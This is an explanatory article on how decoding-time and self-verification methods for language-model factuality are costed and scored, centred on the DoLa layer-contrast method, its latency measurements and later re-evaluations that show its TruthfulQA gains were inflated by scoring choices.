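# What decoding-time and self-verification methods for factuality cost, and how much they gain

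## What is a compute multiplier, and how is factual accuracy measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models often state false things as fluently as true ones. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination; in question-answering tests, the word means an attempted answer that is wrong. Developers can try to reduce hallucinations by retraining the model, or by leaving it unchanged and doing more computation each time it answers. Layer contrast, for example, compares predictions from different depths of the model. Self-consistency draws several answers and returns the most common. In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, checks the draft's claims with separate questions and revises it. In a self-critique loop, the model criticises and rewrites its own draft.

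The compute multiplier is the cost of answering with a method divided by the cost of the baseline, which is one ordinary answer from the same model without the method. "Cost" can mean at least five things, and a claim that a method makes a model "more factual" can also mean several things.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises the numbers in light of the tokens before. After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

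P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. Suppose the prompt "The capital of Australia is" produces logits of 2.0 for "Canberra", 1.3 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 61%, 30% and 8%. At 0.5, they are about 79%, 19% and 1%, so lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely.

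The decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "Canberra", and in principle gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so three answers in ten would name Sydney. Voting methods depend on sampling because ten greedy answers would all be the same. *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) covers dozens of methods that leave the trained model unchanged. Some alter the logits or the rule for picking a token, while others combine several complete answers.

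A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they are all available at the start. It must generate its answer one token at a time, with a new pass through its layers for each, because every token depends on the ones before it. Generating a hundred tokens therefore takes far longer than reading a hundred, even though the arithmetic per token is roughly the same. Serving software can also keep its intermediate results for the prompt in memory and reuse them to generate several answers, so the model processes the prompt only once.

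### Five ways of counting the cost

In an example with invented figures, a model reads a 400-token prompt and generates ten 100-token answers in parallel. Reading the prompt takes 0.1 seconds, and each generated token takes 0.02 seconds. The provider charges four times as much for a generated token as for a prompt token.

| Measure | One answer | Ten samples | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
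| All tokens, prompt read once | 500 | 1,400 | 2.8 |
| Arithmetic operations | roughly as all tokens | roughly as all tokens | about 2.8 |
| Delay, samples in parallel | 2.1 s | 2.5 s | 1.2 |
| Price, prompt billed once | 800 units | 4,400 units | 5.5 |

The delay rises a little because the vote has to wait for the longest answer, which is 120 tokens here. If the hardware could generate only one answer at a time, the ten answers would take about 20 seconds and the delay multiplier would be nearly ten. If the service processes and charges for the prompt again with every sample, the multipliers for all tokens and for price also rise to ten. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counts the prompt this way, once per sample.

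The choice of measure can favour one method over another. Layer contrast generates no additional tokens, so its token multiplier is about 1, but the model does extra arithmetic at every step, which shows up only when operations or delay are measured. The calls in a self-critique loop must run in sequence, because the model needs a draft before it can criticise it, and later calls re-read what earlier ones wrote. Mirzaei measured this re-reading for a related method, in which the model writes eight solutions and then picks the best. That method read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain repeated sampling. Counting only generated tokens therefore understates the compute used by methods that re-read their own work. Mirzaei still uses generated tokens as the main measure because the count doesn't depend on how a provider caches or batches prompts. The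 count includes text the user never sees, such as critiques and checking steps.

### Correct, wrong and declined

A simple way to test a model's factual knowledge is to ask it short questions that each have one right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. One example is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, while a hedged response that gives both the right answer and a wrong one counts as incorrect.

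*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) turns these grades into separate measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the hallucination ratio is the share it answers wrongly. The rest are abstentions, which still count in the total. The hallucination ratio equals the share of questions attempted multiplied by the error rate among those attempts, so it can fall either because the model gets more of its attempts right or because it attempts fewer questions.

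An invented model facing 1,000 questions shows the difference.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination ratio | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 60% | 31.6% |
| Declines more | 300 | 400 | 300 | 30% | 40% | 35.3% |
| Recalls more | 400 | 500 | 100 | 40% | 50% | 42.1% |
| Guesses instead of declining | 320 | 680 | 0 | 32% | 68% | 32.0% |

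The model that declines more has cut its hallucination ratio by a third without answering any more questions correctly. That may be worthwhile, for example in medicine or law, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. But the improvement comes from caution, and ranking the models by hallucination ratio alone would put the more cautious model above the one that recalls a hundred more facts.

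The last column is the score that Wei and colleagues use to put the outcomes into one number. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and of the share of attempts that are correct. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, accuracy is c/(c + i + n), the share of attempts that are correct is c/(c + i), and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A wrong answer thus weighs twice as much in the denominator as a refusal. Guessing can still raise the score, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Turning one refusal into a guess adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, where p is the chance that the guess is right. The F-score therefore rises whenever p is more than half the current F-score. For the invented baseline that threshold is about 16%, so guessing with 20% accuracy improves its score even though it adds 80 false answers. Wei and colleagues suggest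 fixing this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a refusal, and subtracting a fixed penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1, guessing lowers the baseline's score from −0.30 to −0.36 points per question. Choosing the penalty means judging how much harm an error does. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct.

Real models differ in this way too. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined almost none. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined 35.0%. Their F-scores are close, at 38.4 and 35.0, though GPT-4o made far more errors.

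Prompt wording also affects how often a model abstains. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then declined more than 80% of the questions, and the researchers dropped the instruction for those two models. A method that changes the prompt can change the hallucination ratio just by changing how often the model abstains, so a fair test keeps the instruction the same.

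### What the short-answer tests leave out

SimpleQA is deliberately hard. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, so error rates on it are a poor guide to how often a model errs on everyday questions. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of its items are faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) also found topical imbalance and redundant questions, and published a cleaned set of 1,000. A correct short answer also doesn't guarantee a correct long one. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, both on their own and within more complex requests, and found systematic disagreement between the short and long answers.

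Zhao and colleagues used two more question sets. FACTS Parametric contains questions that reflect widespread user interest, some of them phrased like web searches ("highest hockey stadium in india"). Zhao and colleagues suggest that this phrasing may suit Google's models, which matters more when comparing different companies' models than when comparing a method with its own baseline. FRAMES has 824 questions that often need several facts in sequence, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. Its makers designed it for systems that look up documents, but Zhao and colleagues ran it closed-book, so the model had to answer from what it learned in training. A better score on FRAMES may come from better reasoning over facts the model could already recall, so it is weak evidence of better recall.

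### Tests that read probabilities

Some tests measure accuracy without having the model write an answer. They multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each token in a sentence to get the sentence's probability, then compare the probabilities of true and false sentences. These tests suit layer contrast well because it changes the token probabilities.

TruthfulQA is the best known of these tests, though it began as a test of written answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories, to draw out popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In the open-answer version, a response is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score. Because a model could thus score higher on truthfulness just by evading more questions, Lin and colleagues score informativeness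 separately. Their best model was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a person with internet access.

The multiple-choice version has three scores, MC1, MC2 and MC3, but the definitions of MC2 and MC3 vary between published papers. Suppose a question has two true reference answers and three false ones. The model gives the true answers normalised probabilities of 0.30 (the designated best answer) and 0.10, and the false answers 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15.

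- MC1 checks whether the best true answer is more probable than every false one. Here it is, and the question scores 1.
- MC2, as Lin and colleagues define the multiple-choice score, is the total probability on the true answers, here 0.40. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) uses the same definition. *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) and *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025) instead describe a pass or fail according to whether the true answers hold more probability than the false ones, which gives 0.
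- MC3 in *Truth-Aware Context Selection* is the share of true answers that outrank the false ones, here 0.5. In *Quantized but Deceptive* every true answer has to outrank every false one, which gives 0.

The same probabilities can therefore produce any score from 0 to 1. The original definition of MC2 is the one to follow. MC3 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same scoring code.

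The answer options also have weaknesses. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, argued that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice questions without seeing the questions. Many false options are paraphrases of each other, so picking the odd one out works well. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, replied with a two-option version. They found that models' scores on the old and new versions correlate very closely, which suggests that past results are mostly still valid. The odd-one-out trick also requires the model to see all the options at once, whereas the original scoring rates each answer separately. Differences in wording are still a problem when answers are rated separately. According to *judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones,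 so a decoding method that only made "No" more likely would probably score higher.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats misconceptions that many people have written down, so even a sound gain on it doesn't show that the model can recall an obscure date.

FACTOR covers more ordinary facts. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) builds the test by taking factual statements from a body of text and creating false variants of each. The test then checks whether the model assigns the true version a higher probability. Because the model can't decline to answer or choose what to write about, FACTOR misses the errors a model makes when it picks its own claims. The paper presents the test as a complement to checking generated text.

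### Scoring a long answer

A biography or an explanation contains many claims, some true and some false. Factual precision is the share that are true, and the common measure of it comes from *FActScore* (2023). The procedure splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with a single piece of information each, and checks every one against a knowledge source. For a text y,

f(y) = supported facts in y / all facts in y

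and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts to which it responds.

Both halves of that definition allow a score to rise without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 14 of them true, for a precision of 70%. If revision leaves 10 claims, 9 of them true, precision rises to 90%. The reader benefits from seeing one false claim instead of six, but loses five true ones. Refusals can also raise the score, because the average excludes them. If a model scores 80% on 60 famous people and 40% on 40 obscure ones, its average is 64%, but it can reach 80% by declining to write about the obscure ones. *FActScore* warns of both effects and leaves recall, the share of relevant facts that the text includes, to future work. Reports of factual precision therefore need to include the number of claims and the refusal rate.

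The score also depends on assumptions that *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists. Every fact has equal weight, so a wrong cause of death counts the same as a wrong middle name. The knowledge source must not contradict itself, and there must be no dispute about whether it supports a claim. A true claim lowers the score if the source omits it.

### Why seven calls belong beside seven samples

Suppose a model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it three times, and accuracy rises from 40% to 46%. This self-critique loop makes seven calls instead of one, so it uses about seven times the compute, which can raise accuracy even without criticism. To separate the two effects, Mirzaei, following earlier researchers, proposes an equal-compute comparison: spend the same seven calls on seven independent answers and return the most common. If that vote reaches 48%, the loop wasted compute despite its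 six-point gain, because a simpler use of the same budget does better.

Matching the number of calls only roughly equalizes compute, since a critique may be shorter or longer than an answer. If one answer takes 300 tokens and the whole loop takes 1,600, the loop should be compared with a vote among about 5.3 samples. A researcher can estimate that vote's accuracy by measuring voting with five and six samples and interpolating. Mirzaei makes this comparison along a whole curve of accuracy against generated tokens, and a method justifies its extra tokens only if its accuracy is above the curve. On 800 questions, with accuracy near 30%, one standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point gain could easily be chance unless the researcher compares the two methods question by question.

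Methods that generate the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time, because seven samples can run at once but seven dependent calls must run one after another. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare for equality, such as names or dates. Seven biographies will all differ, so there is no majority to return. For long answers, the baseline with the same token count has to be something other than voting, such as another way of combining the same number of drafts.

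## How does contrasting a model's layers work, and what does it cost?

Layer contrast changes how a model picks each token. It needs only one draft, so it can be used for biographies as well as one-word answers. The best-known version is DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers"), which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) based on earlier findings that a model's later layers contribute more factual knowledge than its early ones. In their example, the correct answer is Olympia, the capital of Washington State. The model gives "Seattle" a high probability at every depth, presumably because the word fits the sentence, while the probability of "Olympia" rises only in the later layers. DoLa compares an early layer's prediction with the final one and favours tokens whose probability rose in between.

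### From two models to one

The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses two models, a strong "expert" and a weak "amateur", and favours tokens that are much more likely under the expert than under the amateur. Tendencies that both models share, such as repeating a common phrase, largely cancel out. Li and colleagues wanted more fluent and coherent text, and didn't discuss factual accuracy. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), treats DoLa as the same idea applied to layers.

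Running two models takes more computation than running one because the amateur also has to process the prompt and every generated token. Chuang and colleagues tested this method with LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights). They used the 7B model as the amateur for the three larger ones. Arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the amateur adds about 52% to the work of the 13B model, 21% at 33B and 10% at 65B. If the two models run one after the other, they would take about 1.59, 1.31 and 1.14 times as long as the larger model alone. These estimates are calculated from the delays that Chuang and colleagues measured for each model alone, not from measurements of the pair. Running the models at the same time on separate hardware would avoid most of the added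 delay but none of the added arithmetic.

The amateur also takes up about 13 gigabytes of memory, and it must use the same vocabulary as the expert so that their probabilities can be compared token by token. The smallest model in a family has no smaller model to serve as its amateur. A tiny amateur would use little memory and compute, but Chuang and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the choice of amateur.

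Related methods run the same model twice, with and without a supplied document, and contrast the two predictions. *SFAD* (2026) measured three of them at 0.52 to 0.82 times normal speed, or 1.2 to 1.9 times the delay. DoLa doesn't need a second run because the model computes its early layers on the way to the last one.

### How DoLa picks a token

A model normally computes logits only from its last layer, by multiplying that layer's output by a large matrix called the vocabulary head. DoLa also applies this matrix to the outputs of several earlier layers, which gives a next-token distribution q_j for each early layer j in addition to the usual q_N from the last layer. The early outputs give usable predictions without extra training because each layer adds a correction to a running list of numbers rather than replacing it.

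DoLa then selects the early layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's. It measures the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and at most log 2, about 0.69, when they have no tokens in common. DoLa makes the choice afresh for every token. The selected layer is called M, and each token x receives the score

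F(x) = log( q_N(x) / q_M(x) )

The score is positive if the token gained probability between layer M and the last layer, and negative if it lost probability. Used alone, the score can favor bad choices, because a token that rose from one in a million to one in a thousand scores high but is still very unlikely. DoLa therefore excludes every token whose final probability is below a fraction α of the highest final probability, with α = 0.1. This rule also helps when the model is confident at both layers. If "of" has a probability of 99% at both, its score is close to zero and some unlikely token would score higher, but the rule excludes every other token.

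Suppose the model is completing "The capital of Washington State is", and only four tokens and two early layers matter. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Last layer | Last ÷ layer 16 | Score | DoLa probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 55% | 52% | 50% | 0.91 | −0.10 | 18% |
| Olympia | 10% | 25% | 40% | 4.0 | 1.39 | 78% |
| located | 34.8% | 22% | 8% | 0.23 | −1.47 | 4% |
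| Tacoma | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 10 | excluded | 0% |

Layer 16 diverges more from the last layer (0.098) than layer 24 does (0.027), so DoLa contrasts the last layer with layer 16. The highest final probability is 50%, so the cut-off is 5%, which removes "Tacoma". Without the cut-off, "Tacoma" would have won, because its probability grew tenfold. A softmax over the remaining scores gives the last column. DoLa changes the answer from "Seattle", which greedy decoding would have given, to "Olympia".

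The last step is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Chuang and colleagues added it because DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. The penalty divides positive scores by 1.2, so a score of 1.39 would fall to 1.16. They don't need it when they only score ready-made answers, as in multiple-choice tests.

DoLa promotes whatever the later layers added without checking whether an answer such as "Olympia" is true, so it helps only if those additions tend to be correct. Chuang and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B over 3,250 examples from a dataset of labelled names and recorded which early layer differed most from the last. For ordinary words, this was the input layer 76% of the time, and usually little changed later on. For names, it was the input layer only 36% of the time and one of layers 20 to 30 about 59% of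 the time, so the model's predictions for names were still changing near the end. This doesn't show that the changes made the predictions more accurate, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa can't correct false information the model absorbed in training.

DoLa also needs a little setup. The user divides the layers into two to four groups and tests which group works best on sample questions. DoLa then chooses from only the even-numbered layers in that group, which leaves eight candidates for LLaMA-7B. The best group was the last one for TruthfulQA and the first one for FACTOR and for reasoning problems, so a user who changes the task may have to repeat the test. Using one fixed layer would take 16 to 40 trial runs instead of two to four. Wang and colleagues list sensitivity to the choice of layer among DoLa's weaknesses.

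### Why the delay was so small

Chuang and colleagues measured the delay on the 817 TruthfulQA questions, using prompts that averaged about 250 tokens and answers of exactly 50 tokens. They ran one question at a time (a batch size of 1) on Nvidia V100 GPUs.

| Model | Baseline, ms per token | DoLa, ms per token | Delay multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 45.4 | 48.0 | 1.06 |
| LLaMA-13B | 77.3 | 83.1 | 1.08 |
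| LLaMA-33B | 146.7 | 156.7 | 1.07 |
| LLaMA-65B | 321.6 | 324.9 | 1.01 |

Memory use hardly changed either. At 7B, the peak during generation was 3.6% above the memory occupied beforehand, compared with 2.5% for the baseline.

DoLa adds an estimated 16% to the multiplications LLaMA-7B performs per token, although the measured delay rose by only 6%. LLaMA-7B represents each token as 4,096 numbers and has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each use of the vocabulary head takes 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million, multiplications. DoLa's eight extra uses take about 1.05 billion. Generating a token without DoLa takes about 6.6 billion, roughly one for every weight the model uses.

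The gap arises because the speed depends mainly on how fast the processor can read memory. To produce one token for one user, it has to fetch every weight, and the weights of LLaMA-7B take up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. A V100 reads roughly 900 gigabytes per second and can do more than 100 trillion operations per second, so fetching the weights takes about 15 milliseconds and the multiplications only about a tenth of a millisecond. The extra projections all use the same matrix, which occupies 0.26 gigabytes. Fetching it once for all the layers adds almost no delay, but fetching it again for each of the eight layers adds about 2.3 milliseconds, close to the measured increase of 2.6.

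The percentage was also small because the baseline was slow. It took 45.4 milliseconds per token, three times the 15 milliseconds needed to fetch the weights, and much of the difference was probably software overhead. If a faster system took 15 milliseconds per token, adding the same 2.6 milliseconds would be a 17% increase.

### Larger vocabularies

Contrasting layers takes more computation in many newer models because their vocabularies are several times larger than LLaMA's. With 128,000 tokens and the same 4,096 numbers per token, each projection takes about 524 million multiplications, and eight take 4.2 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3.1 normally does about 7.5 billion multiplications per token, so the eight projections add about 56%. This figure is also calculated, not measured, and the delay should again rise by less.

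*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on five newer models. Four have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has about 16 billion but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

| Model | Vocabulary | Baseline, ms per token | DoLa, ms per token | Delay multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
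| Mistral 7B | 33,000 | 63.66 | 71.88 | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 102,000 | 64.21 | 65.79 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 61.57 | 82.14 | 1.33 |
| GLM-4 9B | 152,000 | 72.39 | 113.26 | 1.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 256,000 | 83.08 | 128.02 | 1.54 |

The three models with the largest vocabularies have by far the largest overheads, as the calculation predicts. But vocabulary size can't be the only cause, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a much smaller overhead than Mistral despite having a vocabulary three times as large. The models also differ in their number of layers and in how efficiently the software runs them, and five models are too few to separate these effects. The range of 1.01 to 1.08 doesn't hold for DoLa in general, since the method increased the delay by more than half on GLM-4 and Gemma 2.

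### From four answers at a time to 128

A large vocabulary doesn't have to make DoLa slow if the software handles the projections well. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) timed each stage of generation while producing four answers at once on eight Nvidia A100 processors. They used SGLang, a program built to serve models quickly. They don't name the model in their timing tables.

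| Stage, 8,000-token context | Regular, ms per token | DoLa, ms per token |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the input token | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Running the layers | 5.56 | 5.49 |
| Vocabulary projection | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Choosing the token | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Sum | 6.03 | 6.21 |

The sums, calculated from the unrounded stages, give a delay multiplier of 1.03, or 1.05 with a 16,000-token context. Both are within the range that Chuang and colleagues reported, even though this system was several times faster.

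The breakdown also supports the memory explanation. Tan and colleagues' version of DoLa projects ten early layers as well as the last. If multiplication limited the speed, the projection stage would take about eleven times as long as usual, but it took less than twice as long. Choosing the token, which probably includes computing the divergences, added more time than projection did. Running the layers took about 90% of the total time with or without DoLa, so doubling the time of the two small stages barely changed the total.

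The result is different when a server handles many users at once. A server that generates 128 answers together fetches the weights once for all of them, but it still does the projections and comparisons separately for each answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000, comparing ten early layers for 128 answers means handling about 164 million probabilities at every step, compared with about 256,000 for one answer from LLaMA-7B.

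Tan and colleagues tested this load on eight Nvidia H100 processors with a 16,000-token context. Regular decoding produced 4,578 tokens per second and DoLa produced 3,362 (73.4% as many), so each DoLa token took 1.36 times as much machine time. For a company that serves many customers, this ratio is a closer estimate of the increase in price than the slowdown of a single answer.

A better-engineered DoLa might lose less than 27% of throughput, because Tan and colleagues took DoLa from its official code but wrote their own method, latent exploration decoding, to run efficiently on large batches. Their method also projects intermediate layers, though to make a reasoning model's samples more varied, and it reached 91.8% of regular throughput under the same load. It also uses somewhat fewer layers than DoLa and measures uncertainty over only the few most likely tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

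These multipliers apply to each token, so DoLa's overhead for a whole answer also depends on whether it changes the answer's length. In Tan and colleagues' tests on mathematics, science and programming, three reasoning models averaged 10,834 tokens per answer without DoLa and 10,780 with it, a token multiplier of about 1.0.

### Later variants

SLED (self logits evolution decoding) uses the early layers more gently. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes the method as comparing the final logits with those of earlier layers, estimating the direction in which the prediction has been moving, and pushing the final logits further that way. The user sets the size of the push and how many top-ranked tokens it affects. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured SLED at 26.91 milliseconds per token on Llama 3.1 8B, 1.08 times as long as greedy decoding. A self-critique loop in the same test took 7.24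 times as long.

Zhang and colleagues measured DoLa at 1.33 times the baseline time per token on a model of the same family and size, but this doesn't establish that SLED is much faster, because the two setups differed a great deal. The baseline took about 25 milliseconds per token in one test and 62 in the other. Only a test of both methods on the same system could separate the effect of the method from that of the software.

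Another variant extrapolates the trend across the model's layers beyond the last one. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this takes 1.08 times as long as greedy decoding on LLaMA-7B. The overhead stays low because the method extrapolates only about 10% of tokens on TruthfulQA and under 2% on FACTOR's Wikipedia questions. Extrapolating every token made generation drastically slower. The paper's figures for greedy decoding and DoLa, 45.4 and 48 milliseconds, are identical to those of Chuang and colleagues, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

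Zhang and colleagues proposed a third approach, ActLCD, in which a small trained network decides at each token whether to apply the contrast. The model has to compute the intermediate layers' logits even when the network skips the contrast, because they are part of the network's input. ActLCD was 3% to 5% slower than DoLa on all five models. Zhang and colleagues call this overhead minimal, which is fair relative to DoLa, but ActLCD took between 1.07 times (DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and 1.62 times (GLM-4) as long as greedy decoding. Unlike DoLa, it also needs a one-time preparation of training data, in which GPT-4o marks the false parts of sample answers.

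### Access to the model's layers

All these methods need the outputs of the model's intermediate layers and a way to change the next-token distribution before the model picks a token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, has both. Zhang and colleagues used a ready-made version of DoLa from Transformers, a widely used software library. Companies that offer closed models through an application programming interface (API) generally return only the text and sometimes the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Their customers therefore can't add layer contrast, though the companies could. Sampling several answers and voting needs only the text, so it also works with closed models.

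## How much does contrasting layers improve factual accuracy?

Chuang and colleagues reported large gains when they introduced DoLa in 2023, but they tested it almost entirely on Meta's first-generation LLaMA models. Other researchers have since found that the scoring inflated the largest of these gains and that DoLa hardly helps newer models answer short factual questions.

### The first results, on LLaMA

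Each cell below gives the score without DoLa and then with it, in percent. For the "true and informative" and "declined" columns, a specially trained version of GPT-3 graded written answers to TruthfulQA questions. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR News | True and informative | Declined | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
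| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 → 64.9 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 49.5 → 62.3 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.9 → 64.6 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The gains on MC2 are several times larger than those on FACTOR, and the 7B model's GSM8K score didn't improve. The written answers improved at every model size, but for different reasons. LLaMA-7B rarely declined to answer with or without DoLa, so its gain came from giving fewer false answers, which fell from 69.6% to 57.9% of the total.

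LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions without DoLa and to only 8.2% with it. Refusals count as truthful, so with fewer of them, false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6% of all questions. The model did get a larger share of its attempts right. If the grader rated every refusal as truthful, about 61% of attempts were false without DoLa and 47% with it. DoLa is therefore the better choice here for a user who wants as many useful answers as possible, but not for one who wants as few false statements as possible.

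Contrastive decoding, the two-model method that DoLa builds on, had the opposite effect. With LLaMA-7B as the amateur, LLaMA-33B declined to answer 62.7% of the questions. As a result, 81.5% of its responses were truthful, but only 36.7% were both truthful and informative.

Chuang and colleagues also tested contrasting layers on two models outside the LLaMA family. On MPT-7B, true and informative answers rose from 26.6% to 46.0%, and FACTOR News from 67.4% to 68.5%. On GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, FACTOR News fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among each question's four options. The researchers suggest that small models store too little factual knowledge for their layers to differ usefully.

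### How the scoring rewarded long answers

DoLa normally uses a softmax to turn each token's raw score into a probability. For TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax and added up the raw scores of an answer's tokens instead of their log-probabilities. They explain in an appendix that this gave better results.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, object that the raw scores are not log-probabilities. A log-probability is never positive, so an extra token cannot raise an answer's total. They found that the raw scores were all positive, so every extra token raises the total.

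Suppose the question is how long to wait before reporting a missing person. The true answer, that there is no need to wait, might take ten tokens, and the false answer, "24 hours", might take three. These token counts are invented.

| Answer | Tokens | Raw score per token | Raw total | Probability per token | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need to wait (true) | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 60% | 0.6% |
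| 24 hours (false) | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 70% | 34.3% |

DoLa gives the false answer a higher raw score and a higher probability at every token, but the true answer has the higher total raw score because it is longer. MC2 is the true answer's share after normalisation. It is about 91% when calculated from the raw totals, e^5.0 / (e^5.0 + e^2.7), but about 2% when calculated from the probabilities, 0.6 / (0.6 + 34.3).

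Proper log-probabilities are also biased towards short answers, but equally so for the baseline and DoLa, so the comparison is fair. With raw scores, the baseline is biased towards short answers and DoLa towards long ones, which happens to help DoLa on TruthfulQA, where the right answer is sometimes the longest.

To measure this effect, Da Silva and colleagues removed the layer contrast. They took the last layer's ordinary logits, shifted them so that none was negative, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 41% to 62%, the same as with DoLa's raw scores. Llama 3 8B's rose from 49% to 65%, compared with 63% for DoLa's raw scores. On nine of the ten models tested, adding the constant did as well as the raw contrast or fell short by less than two points. A 20-point rise in MC2 is therefore not evidence that contrasting layers makes a model more truthful.

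With the softmax restored, LLaMA-7B reaches 52% on MC2 instead of 64%. Chuang and colleagues report almost the same corrected figure, 52.2%, in their appendix. The remaining gain of more than 11 points is large, but Da Silva and colleagues obtained it only by disabling the cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens. With the usual cut-off of α = 0.1, their MC2 was 44%.

### Ten models from seven families

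Da Silva and colleagues then applied the corrected scoring to ten models from seven families, counting Llama 1, 2 and 3 separately. They tried four groups of early layers and six values of α for each model, and reported the combination with the highest MC1 on TruthfulQA or the highest accuracy on FACTOR. Choosing the best of several settings tends to inflate a method's scores, so any bias in these results should favour DoLa.

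| Model | MC2, baseline | MC2, DoLa | FACTOR News, baseline | FACTOR News, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 41% | 52% | 58% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 44% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 49% | 76% | 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37% | 52% | 51% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 48% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58% | 51% | 69% | 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 40% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 54% | 54% | 83% | 82% |
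| Llama 3 70B | 56% | 56% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63% | 46% | 82% | 82% |

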